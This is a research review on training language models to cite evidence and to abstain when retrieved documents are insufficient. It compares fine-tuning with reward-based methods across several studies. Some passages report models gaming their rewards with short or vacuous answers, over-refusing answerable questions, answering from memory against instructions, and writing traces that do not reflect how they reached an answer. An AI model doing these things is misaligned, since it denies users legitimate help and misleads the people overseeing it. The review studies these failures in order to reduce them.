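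Recall of the correct answer rose in seven of the twelve combinations and fell in five. In three of the four models, the untuned version with its best prompt had higher recall than the trace-tuned version with any prompt. In the fourth, Llama, the trace-tuned version's best recall was higher by less than 0.01.

False abstentions explain part of this, because each one scores zero on recall. If they fall evenly across the questions, they account for most of Mistral's drop with the short prompt but only about a third of Qwen 7B's. Untuned models may also get some answers from memory, which raises their recall even though the instructions forbid it.

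Mishra and colleagues treat differences below 0.034 in any of these scores as noise. That threshold is slightly low, because the usual worst-case margin of error for an average over 736 questions is ±0.036, and the difference between two separately measured scores is less certain than either score. The changes in refusal F1 are more than ten times that size.

### Asking for the steps without training

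The long prompt asks untuned models to write the same three stages, and the low scores in its column suggest that asking for evidence steps isn't enough. Mishra and colleagues also tried two established prompting methods: Chain-of-Note, which asks for a note on each document, and *few-shot chain-of-thought*, which puts several worked examples in the prompt.

With Chain-of-Note prompting, every model answered all 128 unanswerable questions. With few-shot chain-of-thought, Llama correctly abstained on 32 of them, Qwen 7B on 38 and Mistral on 85. Both methods produced answers of competitive quality on answerable questions. The models could evidently use the documents, but they often answered even when the evidence was missing.

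The near-zero scores with the 40-word prompt call for more caution because a fixed rule decides whether each response is an abstention. The short prompt never supplies the official sentence, so if the rule depends heavily on that sentence, it could miss responses that decline in other words. Thakur and colleagues used a language model to label the responses and found much more abstention in untuned models.

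However, wording can't be the whole explanation, because untuned Llama used the sentence correctly on only 2 of the 128 questions even when the 195-word prompt included it. An untuned model with a good prompt is still a fairer baseline than one with a 40-word prompt.

### The same examples without the trace

Better scores after trace training could come from the trace, the abstentions in the training data, or general practice at the task. To separate these explanations, Mishra and colleagues trained answer-only versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which learned to produce the final response, including citations and abstentions, without the stages before it.

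With the short prompt, trace training beat answer-only training on every measure. The gap was about 0.14 in refusal F1 and 0.14 to 0.15 in grounding:

| Measure and model | Untuned | Answer-only | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal F1, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.015 | about 0.79 | 0.934 |
| Refusal F1, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.031 | about 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Grounding, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.074 | about 0.71 | 0.857 |
| Grounding, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.031 | about 0.69 | 0.837 |

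The share of the gain that answer-only training delivers by itself is

> share = (answer-only − untuned) / (trace − untuned)

For Llama's refusal F1, this share is (0.79 − 0.015) / (0.934 − 0.015), or about 84%, and Qwen's is about the same. For grounding, it is 81% to 82% in both models.

These shares depend on the weak untuned scores in the first column. If each untuned model instead gets the prompt that gives it the highest refusal F1, the answer-only share of the gain falls to about 80% for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

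The abstention examples are probably the main reason. They make up 294 of the 943 training and validation examples, so both versions were trained on many of them. This agrees with the boundary-training experiment, where abstention examples greatly reduced unsupported answers without any written reasoning.

Mishra and colleagues took their abstention examples from Trust-Align, the training method that Thakur and colleagues later tested. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (2024), which introduced Trust-Align, reports that removing every unanswerable question from the training set lowered Llama 3 8B's overall trust score by 10.2% on one set of ambiguous questions. The score combines correctness, citations and refusals.

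### What the trace added

Training on the trace affected abstention mostly by making the models less likely to decline questions. With answer-only training, the two models declined 52 or 53 of the 608 answerable questions (about 8.6%). With trace training, they declined 17 or 18 (about 2.9%). The approximate 95% interval for the difference is 3 to 8 percentage points.

Unsupported answers also fell, but by less. Judging from the published scores, each model tuned on reasoning traces gave roughly seven to ten fewer of them, out of 128 questions, than its counterpart tuned only on answers. The ESG-Bench results for Llama and Mistral on sustainability reports were in a similar direction.

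A plausible explanation is that the trace makes the model look for partial evidence before it decides. An answer-only model commits to answering or declining with its first word, and may decline if no single document contains the whole answer. A model that has just labelled two documents "partially supports" might combine their facts into an answer. Mishra and colleagues designed the "partially supports" label for this purpose, but they didn't train a version without it, so the explanation remains a guess.

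The grounding results are harder to interpret because a false abstention scores zero on grounding. The roughly 35 extra false abstentions in each answer-only model account for about a third of the gap. That leaves a difference of about 0.1 on the questions both versions could be expected to answer, so the trace seems to improve the cited claims as well.

But the large rise over the untuned models mostly reflects the citation format. The short prompt doesn't ask for citations, and a claim without one gets no credit. With the 195-word prompt, which does ask for them, untuned Llama scored 0.897 on grounding, higher than any trace-tuned model. Against that baseline, Llama shows no gain from tuning to attribute to either the answers or the trace.

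With the better baseline, most of Qwen 7B's grounding gain instead comes with the trace. The untuned model scored 0.651 with the 195-word prompt. Answer-only training scored only slightly higher, at about 0.69 with the short prompt, while training with the trace reached 0.837. So the finding that training on answers alone produces most of the gain is fairly secure for abstention, but not for grounding.

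Untuned Llama's score also shows a limit of the grounding measure. With that prompt, Llama answered 126 of the 128 unanswerable questions. Its average of 0.897 over all the questions it answered or wrongly declined is too high to come from the answerable ones alone. With one point for a perfect response, its responses to unanswerable questions must have earned at least 52 points in total. A response can cite documents accurately for background facts and still give an answer that they don't support.

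### How well did the two training sets match?

Besides the traces, the trace versions had the advantage of more training rows. They trained on 12,659 or 13,349 rows, which is 22% or 29% more than the 10,344 used for the answer-only versions. Each example appears in many rows, with different prompts and tasks. The examples also differ between the two sets being compared, with between 27 and 48 appearing in only one of them.

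The training tasks also differed. Trace training included rows that asked only for document verdicts or only for a conflict type. Those rows could teach a model to read evidence more carefully even if it never wrote a trace at test time. Mishra and colleagues don't report the number of training updates for either version, so the trace versions may have trained for longer.

None of these differences obviously helps the answer-only versions, so if they matter, the trace probably contributes less than 0.14 and the answer-only share of the gain is larger. A cleaner experiment would use the same rows for every method and tune the number of updates separately for each.

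### Supplying one stage at a time

Mishra and colleagues also tested the stages separately by adding correct annotations to the prompt. They gave the model the right verdict and key fact for every document in one condition, the right conflict type in another, and both in a third. If errors at a stage were lowering the scores that depend on it, correct annotations for that stage should raise those scores.

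These are the average changes for the trace-tuned models:

| Measure | Correct conflict type | Correct document notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour adherence | +0.013 | +0.008 | +0.011 |
| Factual grounding | −0.006 | +0.047 | +0.046 |
| Citation precision | −0.005 | +0.033 | +0.034 |
| Single-truth recall | −0.005 | +0.026 | +0.025 |
| Correct choice to answer or abstain | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.004 |

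The notes improved grounding in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. The conflict type slightly improved behaviour adherence in eight of the nine combinations tested, but did not improve any other measure. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that the stages serve separate purposes.

That result follows partly from the scoring. A claim can earn grounding credit only from a document whose correct label is "supports" or "partially supports", so a model given the notes can see which documents are eligible. The judges assess behaviour against a rule for the correct conflict type, which the model is given in the other condition. The model still has to use this information, but scores should improve somewhat even if its own stages contribute little.

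The last row matters more for hallucination. Perfect document notes left the choice between answering and abstaining almost unchanged, with the models choosing correctly on one or two fewer questions out of 736 on average. Before the notes, the trace-tuned models made 18 to 54 wrong choices with each prompt. If mistaken verdicts had caused most of these errors, correct verdicts should have fixed many. The errors more likely arise afterward, when the model judges whether partial evidence adds up to an answer, or from something the notes don't affect.

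Untuned models mostly got worse when they were also given the correct conflict type, and their grounding fell by an average of 0.238. Training therefore seems to teach models how to use this kind of information, even though having the correct type does little to improve their decisions about when to abstain.

### Every unanswerable question came from one source

All 128 unanswerable test questions come from Trust-Align's material, and none of the 608 answerable ones do. Of the answerable questions, 508 have live web search results, and 100 are cases the researchers put together for rarer kinds of conflict. A test question's source therefore shows whether it is answerable.

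The training examples of abstention come from the same material, although the individual examples are different. A model could therefore learn to recognize the style of the documents, or the kind of question that goes with them, and abstain without checking the evidence. Mistral and Qwen 32B abstained on all 128 questions with the short prompt, but either good judgment or this shortcut would produce that result.

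Two people reviewed each of the 128 questions and agreed that the documents were insufficient, which confirms the labels but doesn't rule out a shortcut based on the source of the questions. *RefusalBench* warns that models exploit quirks of particular datasets in fixed tests of refusal, and it generates new test cases by making controlled changes to the text. Removing the decisive document from some of the 508 web questions would produce unanswerable versions in the same style as the answerable ones. If the trained models still abstained on these, the shortcut couldn't explain it.

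Abstention training with Trust-Align transferred badly to Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft questions, where the trained models became overcautious. The benchmark's default search returns the key passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions, so missing evidence can explain only a small part of that caution. Mishra and colleagues used different training targets, and their models might do better, but their benchmark can't show whether they do.

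Both the answer-only and the trace versions could use any shortcut, so a shortcut would cast more doubt on their high scores than on the gap between them. The gap could still change on harder questions, such as those where abstaining requires noticing that one fact is missing from otherwise relevant documents. On these, the steps might help more than they do here, or the verdicts might become less reliable.

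### Would any other text have worked?

Like Sun and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues didn't train a version on free-form reasoning. They also didn't train one on traces with the wrong content, which would test whether the steps' accuracy matters.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* includes that second control. The paper trained Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B on questions about supplied passages. Each training target included a short trace that classified the question and then quoted the relevant fact. For the control, the trace contained the wrong category and an irrelevant fact, but the answer was still correct.

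The wrong traces didn't consistently lower accuracy. In one example, the Llama model trained on them had to identify where a man worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University. It quoted a fact about a Royal Air Force college, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". It had apparently learned to find the answer without relying on the text it had just written.

The experiment used smaller models and didn't test abstention. Still, an improvement from training on accurate traces doesn't by itself show that their accuracy caused it. Repeating Mishra and colleagues' experiment with scrambled verdicts would show whether it did for their method. If false abstentions stayed at 17 or 18, the document judgments couldn't have caused the reduction.

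### Ten times as much text

Writing the trace makes a model's output about ten times as long, because the model has to discuss every document before it answers. The benchmark supplies an average of five documents per question, and a system that retrieved 20 would need longer traces. If a plain answer took 80 tokens and the model generated 50 tokens per second, writing the trace would increase the wait from 1.6 to 16 seconds.

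In return for the higher running cost, the trace-tuned models wrongly declined about 57 fewer questions per 1,000 answerable ones and gave roughly 55 to 80 fewer unsupported answers per 1,000 unanswerable ones. That could be worthwhile for someone checking a contract, but a busy help desk might be better served by answer-only training with many examples of abstention, which achieves most of the improvement at a fraction of the running cost.

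A developer might also keep some of the benefit without waiting for the model to write out its steps, as Yu and colleagues did by training a model on a mix of notes and direct answers. Mishra and colleagues' training mixture already includes rows that ask only for the final response. Testing their trace-tuned models this way would help show how much of the 0.14 gain comes from learning the steps and how much from writing them out each time.

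## Do rewards for each step work better than imitation?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own responses instead of training it to imitate written examples. In most of the experiments below, models trained with rewards beat models trained by imitation. Most of the gain usually comes from rewarding the final response, and rewarding individual steps adds a few points of accuracy. None of the experiments isolates the effect of step rewards on abstention.

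### A reward that pays for lucky guesses

Suppose the model is asked what year the town hall opened, and the documents don't say, but the model can narrow it down to six equally plausible years. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing scores 1/6 on average and abstaining scores 0. Training therefore favors guessing, even though any guess would be an unsupported answer.

The usual training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same question and compares their rewards. Each response gets an *advantage*:

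> A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here is a group of eight responses to the town hall question, scored in two ways:

| Response | Number in group | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
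| Lucky guess ("1887") | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +2.12 |
| Wrong year | 5 | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward discourages abstentions as much as answers that give the wrong year. The three-way reward scores the two differently, so the model learns to prefer abstaining to being wrong.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the right-or-wrong reward with the three-way reward on questions with retrieved documents. Averaged over four question sets, untuned Llama 3.1 8B answered 37.7% correctly and 54.1% wrongly, and abstained on about 8%. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, it answered 52.2% correctly and abstained on only 0.1%. With the three-way reward, it answered 44.4% correctly and 18.8% wrongly, and abstained on about 37%. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

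The lucky guess still has the highest advantage in the table under either reward. Wei and colleagues score whether an answer is true but not whether evidence supports it, so their method reduces wrong answers without teaching the model that a right answer also needs evidence.

### How much should an abstention earn?

Rewarding abstention can easily make a model abstain too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B as a search agent, a model that runs its own searches before answering. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. When they started reinforcement learning from the untuned model and gave each abstention a fixed reward of 0.05, the model abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly.

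The advantage formula suggests why such a small reward can do so much damage. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the mean reward is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is about 0.0165, so the abstention's advantage is +2.65. A correct answer with a reward of 1 would get the same advantage in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. A model that rarely answers correctly early in training will produce many groups like this. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse with a three-way reward. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards no longer differ and learning stops.

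Zhang and colleagues therefore set the abstention reward separately for each question. They first estimate p, the probability that an agent trained without abstention answers it correctly. The base reward for abstaining is

> 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. Suppose p is 0.3. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average, so abstention wins. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only about 0.21, so the model does better to answer. The break-even probability falls from 50% to about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch, and raises it when the model abstains less often.

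They got the best results after first fine-tuning the model on 5,000 search records written by a stronger model. This table compares the averages on three question sets (all figures are percentages, with wrong answers calculated from the other two columns):

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with abstentions in 20% of examples | 51.2 | 13.1 | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for abstaining | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
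| Reinforcement learning, fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, question-specific reward, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |

The question-specific reward lowered wrong answers by almost 16 points and correct answers by 2.3 points. The fixed reward lowered wrong answers by about the same amount, but correct answers fell by 6.4 points. Both reinforcement learning versions with an abstention reward also gave fewer wrong answers than imitation, although they had more training.

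Adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning, without a separate abstention reward, had unpredictable effects. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, a model trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, while one fine-tuned beforehand abstained on only 1.8%. A training mixture that works well for supervised fine-tuning may therefore not suit reinforcement learning.

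*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstention the same reward as a correct answer. The system retrieves web documents about each response, and a second model checks whether the response contradicts them. The response scores 0 if any part of it does and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" scores 1.

If the model were trained on this reward alone, its best policy would be to abstain on every question. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages this, since the original model usually tries to answer. The penalty has to be strong enough, because when Chen and colleagues weakened it, the model exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative responses.

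With a suitable penalty, reward training reduced Qwen3 8B's share of wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%, averaged over PopQA and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning on the most factual of the model's own responses reduced that share only to 60.2%. On PopQA, the rewarded model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer every time, its accuracy was 20.6%, versus 20.2% before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

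This experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about detailed scores. An alternative reward gave credit for the share of claims that the documents supported. It reduced wrong answers only to 42.3%. It also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, from 54.7% to 42.2%, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it only to 53.9%. With the per-claim reward, the model had learned to earn credit by making safe generalizations and true but irrelevant statements.

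The model being trained is never given the retrieved documents, which are used only to grade it. The experiment therefore shows that rewards can teach a model when to rely on its memory. Training a model to answer from documents needs a reward that depends on what those documents contain.

### Rewarding the decision about sufficiency

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a reward in *GRACE*. They started with questions for which people had already marked the necessary passages and sentences, then created contexts with and without that evidence.

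Five retrieval methods each supply a set of passages for every question. One matches words, one compares meanings, one adds a second model that reorders the results, one returns the marked passages, and one picks passages at random. For each method, the researchers randomly divide the questions in half. In the answerable half, they include the marked passages, replacing the lowest-ranked results if necessary. In the unanswerable half, they replace every marked passage with a distractor.

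The random division differs between retrieval methods, so the same question can be answerable in one example and unanswerable in another. This prevents a model from learning to abstain just by recognizing certain questions, a shortcut that was possible in the benchmark of Mishra and colleagues. The distractors also vary in difficulty.

The unanswerable contexts leave out partial evidence. HotpotQA questions usually need two passages, and the method removes both, but a real search may find one and miss the other. Boundary training deliberately included such cases.

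The model has two permitted output formats. It can quote evidence and then answer, or it can declare the evidence insufficient and then, if it likes, offer an answer from memory. The reward has three stages, and a failure at either of the first two ends the scoring:

1. *Format.* A valid output earns 0.5. An invalid one scores 0 in total.
2. *Sufficiency.* The correct choice between quoting evidence and declaring it insufficient earns another 1.
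3. *Content.* If the model correctly chose to quote evidence, it also earns α × (overlap with the marked evidence) + β × (overlap with the reference answer).

The overlap measure is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has m words and the texts have a and b words, the score is 2m/(a + b).

Suppose the documents include the library notice, a sentence saying that the town hall opened in 1887, and another dating its clock to 1902. The marked evidence is "readers can borrow its children's books from the town hall" and "The town hall opened in 1887", 16 words in all. Zhao and colleagues don't give the values of α and β, so this example sets both to 1:

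| Output | Format | Sufficiency | Evidence | Answer | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes both sentences, answers "1887" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.50 | +0.97 |
| Quotes only the town hall sentence, answers "1887" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 3.05 | +0.58 |
| Quotes both sentences, answers "1902" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.50 | +0.10 |
| Declares the evidence insufficient | 0.5 | 0 | – | – | 0.50 | −1.65 |

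The second output quotes 6 of the 16 words, so its evidence score is 2 × 6/(6 + 16) = 0.55. The third has a slightly positive advantage even though its answer is wrong, because the false abstention lowers the group's average. The reward scores some of the steps, but every word in an output gets the same advantage, so the model can't learn from it which step went wrong.

If the marked passages are missing, an output that quotes other text earns 0.5 whether it answers "1887" or "1902", so a lucky guess presented as supported gains nothing. Correctly declaring the evidence insufficient earns 1.5. However, the model also earns 1.5 if it declares the evidence insufficient and then guesses, and the evaluation counts this as a correct abstention because it includes the warning.

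The reward also favors answering. If the model assigns probability s to the evidence being sufficient, and the expected content reward is c when it is, then quoting evidence earns 0.5 + s(1 + c) on average and declaring it insufficient earns 0.5 + (1 − s). Quoting earns more whenever s is above 1/(2 + c). With c = 1.5, that threshold is about 29%. It is below 50% for any positive content reward, which is low for uses where an unsupported answer is harmful.

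### GRACE against fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, and separately on 2,593 from QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. The fine-tuned versions used the same constructed data. Their targets contained the marked evidence and the answer, or a fixed statement that the question was unanswerable. These are the percentages of answerable and unanswerable test questions that each version handled correctly, along with its balanced accuracy:

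| Model | Version | QASPER: answerable | QASPER: unanswerable | QASPER: balanced | HotpotQA: answerable | HotpotQA: unanswerable | HotpotQA: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Untuned | 78.8 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 89.5 | 60.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Fine-tuned | 62.3 | 67.3 | 64.8 | 84.1 | 44.1 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | ARENA | 73.5 | 20.7 | 47.1 | 90.5 | 38.7 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | Trust-Align | 36.8 | 61.0 | 48.9 | 11.5 | 96.6 | 54.0 |
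| Qwen3 4B | GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.6 | 91.6 | 66.2 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untuned | 70.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 | 27.4 | 89.2 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 62.8 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 87.5 | 50.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRACE | 70.1 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 88.9 | 44.6 | 66.7 |

On QASPER, GRACE beat fine-tuning by more than 9 points in both models. The approximate 95% interval for Qwen's gain is 5 to 14 points. The HotpotQA results are weaker. The interval for Qwen's 3.7-point gain over the untuned model includes zero, and fine-tuning did slightly better than GRACE in Llama. That difference in Llama comes from 12 of the 204 unanswerable questions and could also be due to chance. Each version had only one training run.

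The 14.8-point gap between GRACE and fine-tuning for Qwen on HotpotQA exists mostly because fine-tuning made the model worse. The fine-tuning targets quoted evidence but contained no free reasoning, whereas the GRACE models reasoned before giving their scored output. Qwen3 is a reasoning model, and Twist and colleagues found that training on targets without reasoning can suppress its reasoning traces. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that the missing reasoning hurt the model. A fairer test of imitation would be to fine-tune the model on full reasoning traces for the same questions.

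ARENA, an earlier reinforcement learning method, uses a reward that doesn't account for missing evidence, which gives the model an incentive to guess. It answered answerable questions well but also tried to answer most of the unanswerable ones. The released 8B version recognized none of the 204 unanswerable HotpotQA questions.

Trust-Align, which uses direct preference optimization, errs in the opposite direction. Its Qwen version correctly handled 96.6% of unanswerable HotpotQA questions but only 11.5% of answerable ones. This matches the excessive caution Thakur and colleagues observed on Minecraft questions. The two methods also used their own training data, so they differ from GRACE in more than their rewards.

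GRACE also outperformed fine-tuning in Qwen when other retrieval methods were used at test time. With word matching, its balanced accuracy was 72.7% on QASPER and 77.3% on HotpotQA, compared with 63.3% and 68.2% for fine-tuning. With reordered search results, it was 75.5% and 77.0%, compared with 66.7% and 61.3%. In Llama, GRACE again scored higher than fine-tuning on QASPER and lower on HotpotQA with both methods, but one of the published Llama rows repeats several figures from fine-tuned Qwen, which may be a copying error.

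Transfer between datasets was weaker. A GRACE model trained on the other dataset reached a balanced accuracy of 75.1% on HotpotQA, about the same as untuned Qwen's 75.2%. This suggests that a developer with no labeled examples from the target collection would do no better with GRACE than with a good prompt. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call the method robust because overall accuracy was only a few points lower than for the version trained on HotpotQA.

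### Good answers with poor quotations

Rewarding the evidence improved the quotations. In one ablation on HotpotQA, Zhao and colleagues gave credit only for exact matches instead of partial overlap. The overlap between the quoted and marked evidence fell from 70.4% to 21.8%, but accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 91.6% to 92.6%. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 77.7%.

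Exact matches are hard to achieve for long quotations, so the model probably received little reward for trying. It nevertheless kept finding the right answers. A reader who wants to check an answer benefits from the better quotations, but they don't seem to be what made the answers correct. (Whether a quotation reflects how the model reached its answer is a separate question.)

Simpler training data, with only marked passages in answerable contexts and only distractors in unanswerable ones, lowered balanced accuracy to 75.5%. Using a single retrieval method lowered it to 75.9%. Neither drop is large for a test of this size. Weighting evidence and answers equally lowered balanced accuracy more, to 72.8%.

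No ablation removed the reward for judging whether the evidence is sufficient, which is probably the most important reward for abstention. Zhao and colleagues argue that existing search agents judge evidence poorly because they are rewarded only for the final answer. On HotpotQA, those agents correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient about 70% of the time, compared with 83.7% for GRACE. But the agents were trained on different data from GRACE, and in normal use they could search again instead of deciding after one attempt.

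### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

More direct tests come from search agents trained with and without step rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, developed ReasonRAG, which scores a step by running several possible continuations from it:

> step score = average of (answer score × α^number of steps)

The factor α is below 1, so shorter routes score higher. If two of four continuations reach the right answer in three steps and the others fail, an α of 0.9 gives a score of 2 × 0.9³/4 ≈ 0.36. GPT-4o generated the steps, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to prefer the higher-scoring step in each of 13,289 pairs.

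These scores still depend entirely on final answers, so an irrelevant search gets credit if it happens to precede a correct guess. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) added a judge that checks whether each step is logical and supported by the retrieved documents. They also trained a version without the judge, in which steps earn credit only through the answers they lead to.

*ProRAG* (Wang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) scores each step during online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own new attempts. The scores come from a judge model trained on GPT-4o's comparisons. The words in each step receive an advantage based on that step's score, in addition to the one for the final answer, so the model can learn that its second search was poor even if its first was good.

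In Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, the main ablation rewards steps for finding the evidence that people had marked. This table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. The first three rows are averages over the same five question sets, and the last is for HotpotQA alone:

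| Method | Model | Imitation | Final answer scored | Steps scored as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonRAG | Qwen2.5 7B | 23.9 | 32.0 | 34.5 |
| PRO-Step | Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| ProRAG | Qwen3 8B | 29.0 | 32.9 | 38.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5 4B | – | 57.7 | 61.4 |

(The ProRAG paper gives 33.6% for the version with only the final answer scored, but its five results average 32.9%.)

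In ReasonRAG, the imitation version trained on the preferred steps from the same pairs as the preference-trained version, so GPT-4o's good examples can't explain preference training's 10.6-point lead. The lead must come from seeing the worse alternatives or from the different training method. In PRO-Step, the gap between imitation and preference training is smaller, at 4.3 points.

ReasonRAG's comparison between outcome and step rewards is less well controlled. The step version learned from GPT-4o's searches, while the outcome version learned from its own. The outcome version reached 32.0% with 10,000 questions, but only 21.3% with the same 5,000 questions as the step version. Step rewards may work better when data is scarce, but learning from GPT-4o, a stronger model, could account for some of the benefit here.

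The comparison between ProRAG's versions in the table is more informative because they start from the same fine-tuned model. About two-thirds of ProRAG's 5.3-point gain came from PopQA, whose questions usually need only one search. On MuSiQue, the hardest set of multi-step questions, the step rewards made almost no difference (23.2% against 23.5%). These results fit poorly with the theory that step rewards help mainly by locating errors in long chains of reasoning.

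In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues started from a better model, which they had already fine-tuned on steps that the judge approved. The average was 38.3% with no weight on the step scores, 40.7% at a weight of 0.3, and 38.4% at 0.9, so weighting the step scores too heavily can cancel out the benefit.

Xu and colleagues found that step rewards barely helped on their own. Their model scored 46.8% before training and 47.3% after training only on rewards for finding evidence. Training only on a reward for the final answer raised the score to 57.7%, and combining both kinds of reward raised it to 61.4%. The combination still scored 60.2% when simple rules checked the steps without access to the marked evidence, so most of the benefit of adding step rewards didn't depend on human labels.

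One reason the combination could work is that outcome rewards provide no training signal when every response in a group is correct, because the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. If the model found the right evidence in half of those responses and guessed in the other half, a step reward still separates them. This would also help with answers that are true but unsupported.

However, all four experiments scored matches with a reference answer and did not measure abstention, so their gains could include correct answers from memory. PRO-Step's judge comes closest to penalizing such answers, since it can reject a step that reaches the right answer without evidence. Training with and without that judge on GRACE's paired contexts would show whether step rewards reduce unsupported answers or only help a model find more correct ones.

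## Do the written steps show how the answer was reached?

Not necessarily. A model can write an accurate evidence trace and still get its answer in another way, such as by remembering it. Researchers use "faithful" for at least three different properties of a trace:

| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The documents back up the statements in the trace | Compare the trace with the documents |
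| Consistency | The answer follows from the trace | Compare the trace with the answer |
| Causation | What the model wrote in the trace led it to that answer | Change the trace and see whether the answer changes |

Suppose a model learned from a local history in its training data that the town hall opened in 1887. When asked for the year, it quotes the sentence "The town hall opened in 1887" from a library notice it was given, then answers "1887". The notice supports the trace, and the trace is consistent with the answer. But if someone changes the year to 1902 in both the notice and the trace, and the model still answers "1887", the answer must have come from memory.

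The original answer was acceptable because the documents supported it. But a model that relies on memory may also answer "1887" when the document with the year is missing, so a model that writes good traces on answerable questions won't necessarily abstain on unanswerable ones.

### A reward for faithful traces

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, a reinforcement learning method for questions that require facts from several documents. CRAFT is meant to keep models from giving right answers with wrong reasons, which a reward based only on the final answer can't detect.

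In one of their examples, the model had to find the average income in the home country of the creator of the television series *MacGruder and Loud*. Qwen2.5 7B correctly named Aaron Spelling, but then confused him with Lorraine Crosby, who appears in an irrelevant document, and concluded that the creator was English. Yet it answered with the figure for the United States, $59,039, which was correct.

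CRAFT's full format has four parts: a plan that divides the question into smaller ones, a list of the documents to use, the reasoning with citations, and the answer. Shorter formats leave out the plan, the list, or both, and the shortest contains only the answer. The 7B model's output averages 145 tokens in the full format and 11 in the answer-only one.

Training adds up to four rewards, each worth at most 1:

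1. *Format*: 1 if the output contains every required part in the right order.
2. *Documents*: 1 if the model lists exactly the documents that the dataset marks as necessary, 0.5 if its list only partly matches them, and 0 if it includes none of them.
3. *Answer*: 1 for an exact match with a reference answer.
4. *Judge*: the share of up to four yes-or-no checks that the trace passes.

Fixed rules determine the first three rewards, and an invalid format cancels the document and answer rewards. For the fourth, a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only listed documents, and leads to the answer, and whether the cited documents support its claims.

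In the *MacGruder and Loud* example, the untuned model listed documents 7 and 13 and failed all four checks. The trained model listed documents 1, 7 and 9 and passed all four. If the trained model's list is correct, its response would earn 4 points and the untuned model's would earn 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 2.5. A reward based only on the answer would give both responses the same score.

The judge's comparison with the documents measures support, and the other checks measure consistency, but none of them measures whether the written steps caused the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and use "faithfulness" only for properties of the written trace, not for the model's internal computation.

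### CRAFT from 0.5B to 7B

Liu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They also fine-tuned each size on the same data by imitation. This table gives averages over the three datasets for the full format. For the last three columns, the judge gave each trace a single verdict, so a trace that passed only some of the checks could still fail (all figures are percentages):

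| Model size | Untuned: correct | Imitation: correct | CRAFT: correct | Untuned: traces passed | Imitation: traces passed | CRAFT: traces passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.5B | 7.0 | 26.1 | 38.9 | 9.7 | 25.4 | 45.7 |
| 3B | 25.1 | 38.6 | 51.5 | 41.6 | 54.0 | 66.4 |
| 7B | 50.1 | 50.5 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 92.3 |

The smaller models' gains came partly from learning the format. Before tuning, the 1.5B model almost never produced a valid full trace, and the 3B model did so only 13% of the time. The 7B model already did so 94% of the time, so its gains must come mostly from something else.

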